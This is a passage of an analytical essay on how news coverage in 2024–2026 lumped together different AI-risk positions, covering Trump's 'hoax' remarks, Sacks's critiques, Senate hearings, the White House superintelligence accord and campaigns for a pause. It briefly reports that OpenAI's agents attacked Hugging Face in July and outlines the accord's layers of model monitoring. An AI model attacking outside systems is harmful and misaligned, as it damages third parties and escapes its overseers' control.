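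Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Many of the companies that had lobbied him had a different objection, that the bill demanded too much.

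A headline saying that Newsom had sided with Silicon Valley would have been right about the result but wrong about the reason he gave. That may not have been his real reason, since technology companies had lobbied against the bill and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had publicly opposed it. There is no evidence that he would have signed it if reporters had described the two sides more accurately.

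### Trump's "hoax" and the people it covered

Events in September 2026 illustrated the easy-target route. Congress returned from recess on Monday 14 September to urgent warnings about AI and little agreement on what to do, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). That day Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he was responding to Amodei, Altman and Musk.

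Trump also called the "AI Hoax" the work of "Radical Left" Democrats and compared it to their "Global Warming Scam", in a post that indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* reproduces. A week later he wrote that "the same people" had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in twelve years, according to Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026).

The people Trump was answering don't fit this description. Musk had spent heavily to get Trump elected in 2024, and Altman had met Trump the week before at the Republican midterm convention. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a hearing on AI risk later that month, is a Republican. Trump also dismissed the idea of robots marching into American cities, but Amodei had warned about a botnet. If a president only has to reject the robots, he doesn't have to say whether he thinks the botnet is possible.

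It is less clear that the press gave Trump this target. Axios did use the phrase "Trump's war on AI doomers" in the headline of *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), which puts everyone Trump attacked under one label. But David Sacks had used "Doomer" in 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser, so Axios may have taken the word from the administration.

Trump's critics sometimes accept his comparison of AI fears to climate change but draw the opposite conclusion from it. The headline of Gearino's (2026) Inside Climate News article, *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial*, links the dismissal of AI fears to the denial of climate change. Trump did dismiss both, but the parallel could suggest that scientists agree about the risk of extinction from AI as much as they do about global warming.

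### Merging by people who want regulation

People who want stricter rules also benefit when coverage merges separate positions. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs network in Washington state, that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey's question also covered outcomes other than extinction, so his summary is more alarming than the researchers' answers.

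Common Dreams reports that in November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more of the companies' engineers and scientists needed to warn about catastrophe before Congress acted. Alexandr Wang, whose warning prompted her post, had not asked for the pause or the ban on superintelligence that she wanted. His warning is a fair argument for Congress to act, but much weaker support for her particular remedies.

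News reports sometimes grouped the same people together but gave them opposite positions. The Associated Press wrote that Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for greater government oversight, while Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reported that the companies wanted to regulate themselves instead. The Associated Press also quotes Altman's own, more specific statement that he wanted the government's help with international coordination. Critics could have cited one report to accuse him of seeking government control and the other to accuse him of avoiding it.

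### Where officials drew distinctions

According to Truthout, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters on 15 September that he thought the hoax Trump meant was the claim that everyone would be dead within a decade. This is a much narrower claim than Trump's, and someone could accept it and still worry about hacking or jobs. But Johnson was rejecting a prediction that few people had made. Even Evan Hubinger's estimate implied that people would probably still be alive.

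Sacks, who by then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was more precise. He wrote on 13 September that if Amodei and Altman thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they should slow down without waiting for permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. Sacks separated their request from Senator Bernie Sanders's call to "shut it all down", and accused the two executives of specific interests:

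- They could face large product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.
- They wanted exemptions from antitrust law, which he said would let them form a cartel.
- They wanted a government approval process that would override product liability.

These accusations are easier to check than a general charge of hype, because a reporter can compare each one with what Amodei and Altman proposed. Sacks also offered a test. If the companies slowed down, they would earn goodwill, and if they did not, "we'll know" they were after regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. But Amodei said he wanted a law because one company can break a voluntary promise while another keeps it. A company that feared this might fail Sacks's test and still be sincere.

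Sacks was less careful the next day. He told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Last year Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at one in four, and he thinks companies and governments can reduce it.

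Reporters should not group even Trump and Sacks together without some explanation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the rules would protect those same leaders from competition. In May 2025, Sacks had called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought Anthropic exaggerated them, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that praises him. "The White House dismissed the warnings as self-interested" would group Trump, who called the danger a hoax, with Sacks, who thought some of it was real.

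### Who got to speak to senators

Sanders arranged a private briefing on AI's dangers for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. None of them is known mainly for work on jobs, discrimination or surveillance.

Stan's article appeared on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Sanders may have planned the briefing in response to the headlines or to the attack in July. Hinton's fame could explain his invitation, but Cotra's direct knowledge of the event was a good reason to invite her, whether or not reporters had heard of her.

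On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, testified to Hawley's subcommittee. His opening statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) was more specific than most headlines. He said that companies planned to automate AI research and guessed that there was a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028. He had been a regular source for reporters since leaving OpenAI, but it is unclear whether the subcommittee called him for that reason.

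### From the warnings to the White House accord

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The timing alone does not show that the coverage led to the accord. A two-sided version of the story would have industry asking for restraint and the president giving in.

The order of events fits that account, but other causes fit too. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and voters were angry about data centres before the November elections. Trump had introduced his own AI rules in June, according to The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026). In August, Sacks was arguing against compulsory pre-release tests, so officials were already discussing outside checks on models before Coxon became known. A draft of the accord from before September, or an account from someone who helped write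 it, would be better evidence.

The accord was also far from what most of the people warning about AI wanted. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee. The companies would also meet regularly to agree on standards. This resembles the first of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluators, but nothing in the description would slow the companies down or address jobs or discrimination. The accord is voluntary and has no government-appointed auditor.

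Even the people who welcomed the accord understood it differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). A headline like "Tech leaders agree to police AI" would miss the most important disagreement, which was whether the government should now do anything more.

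Terms can also spread from officials to the press. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a definition within 60 days. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence use the word to mean systems far more capable than people. Under the new official usage, a careless reader could think they want to ban ordinary AI such as spam filters. Common Dreams has already had to tell its readers that when Wang wrote "superintelligence" he wasn't using Trump's new term for AI.

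Trump's allies were also casting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. A memo presented him as the poster child of effective altruism, though Anthropic says he sympathises with some of the movement's ideas but does not belong to it. Trump still invited him to dinner at the White House that weekend, according to Ya Libnan's *AI's man of the moment* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

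### Do simple stories get laws made?

Some campaigners would say this precision is a luxury, because legislators have little time and a majority always includes people who support a bill for different reasons. If every supporter has to explain how they differ from the others, the public hears only disagreement, and the companies carry on as before.

There is some evidence for this view. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed information about AI policy to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Stories attracted about as much engagement as expert information. Engagement here meant opening an email or clicking on a link, which is an early step toward voting for a bill but far short of it.

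A campaign that started in December 2026 relies on the same idea. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, another Associated Press report, describes a seven-figure effort by a group called Irreplaceable to halt all frontier AI development. The effort is based on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Phil Aroneanu, the group's director, thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

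The freeze campaign is a mixed precedent. It brought together churches, unions and scientists, and drew about a million demonstrators to New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year, but the Senate did not, and no freeze followed. The campaign's admirers credit it with pushing Ronald Reagan towards arms control. That is possible, but the change of Soviet leader in 1985 may also have contributed.

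California offers a better test because legislators tried twice. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom sought advice from an expert group co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on the group's report. It requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to hire auditors. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Finding out who had raised which objections may have helped SB 53 pass, or it may have passed simply because it asked for less.

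Coalition members can also make a simple demand together without pretending to share a reason for it. Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety's political arm backed the same bill, and neither had to adopt the other's fears. A reporter can give both the shared demand and the separate reasons in one sentence: "Hinton, who fears a catastrophe, and a group that wants public computing power both support the bill." This makes the coalition look broader than "AI safety advocates support the bill" would, so accurate reporting doesn't always hurt campaigners.

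Reporters have no duty to help a bill pass, even when accurate coverage makes passage harder. Coverage that merges separate positions is useful to whoever needs it at the time, as Trump and Ansari both found. By December, Congress was considering federal safety standards, compulsory evaluations, incident reports, a "kill switch" and Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence, with no consensus on which to put into law. A legislator who has read only that experts want action on AI can't tell which of these five measures those experts asked for.
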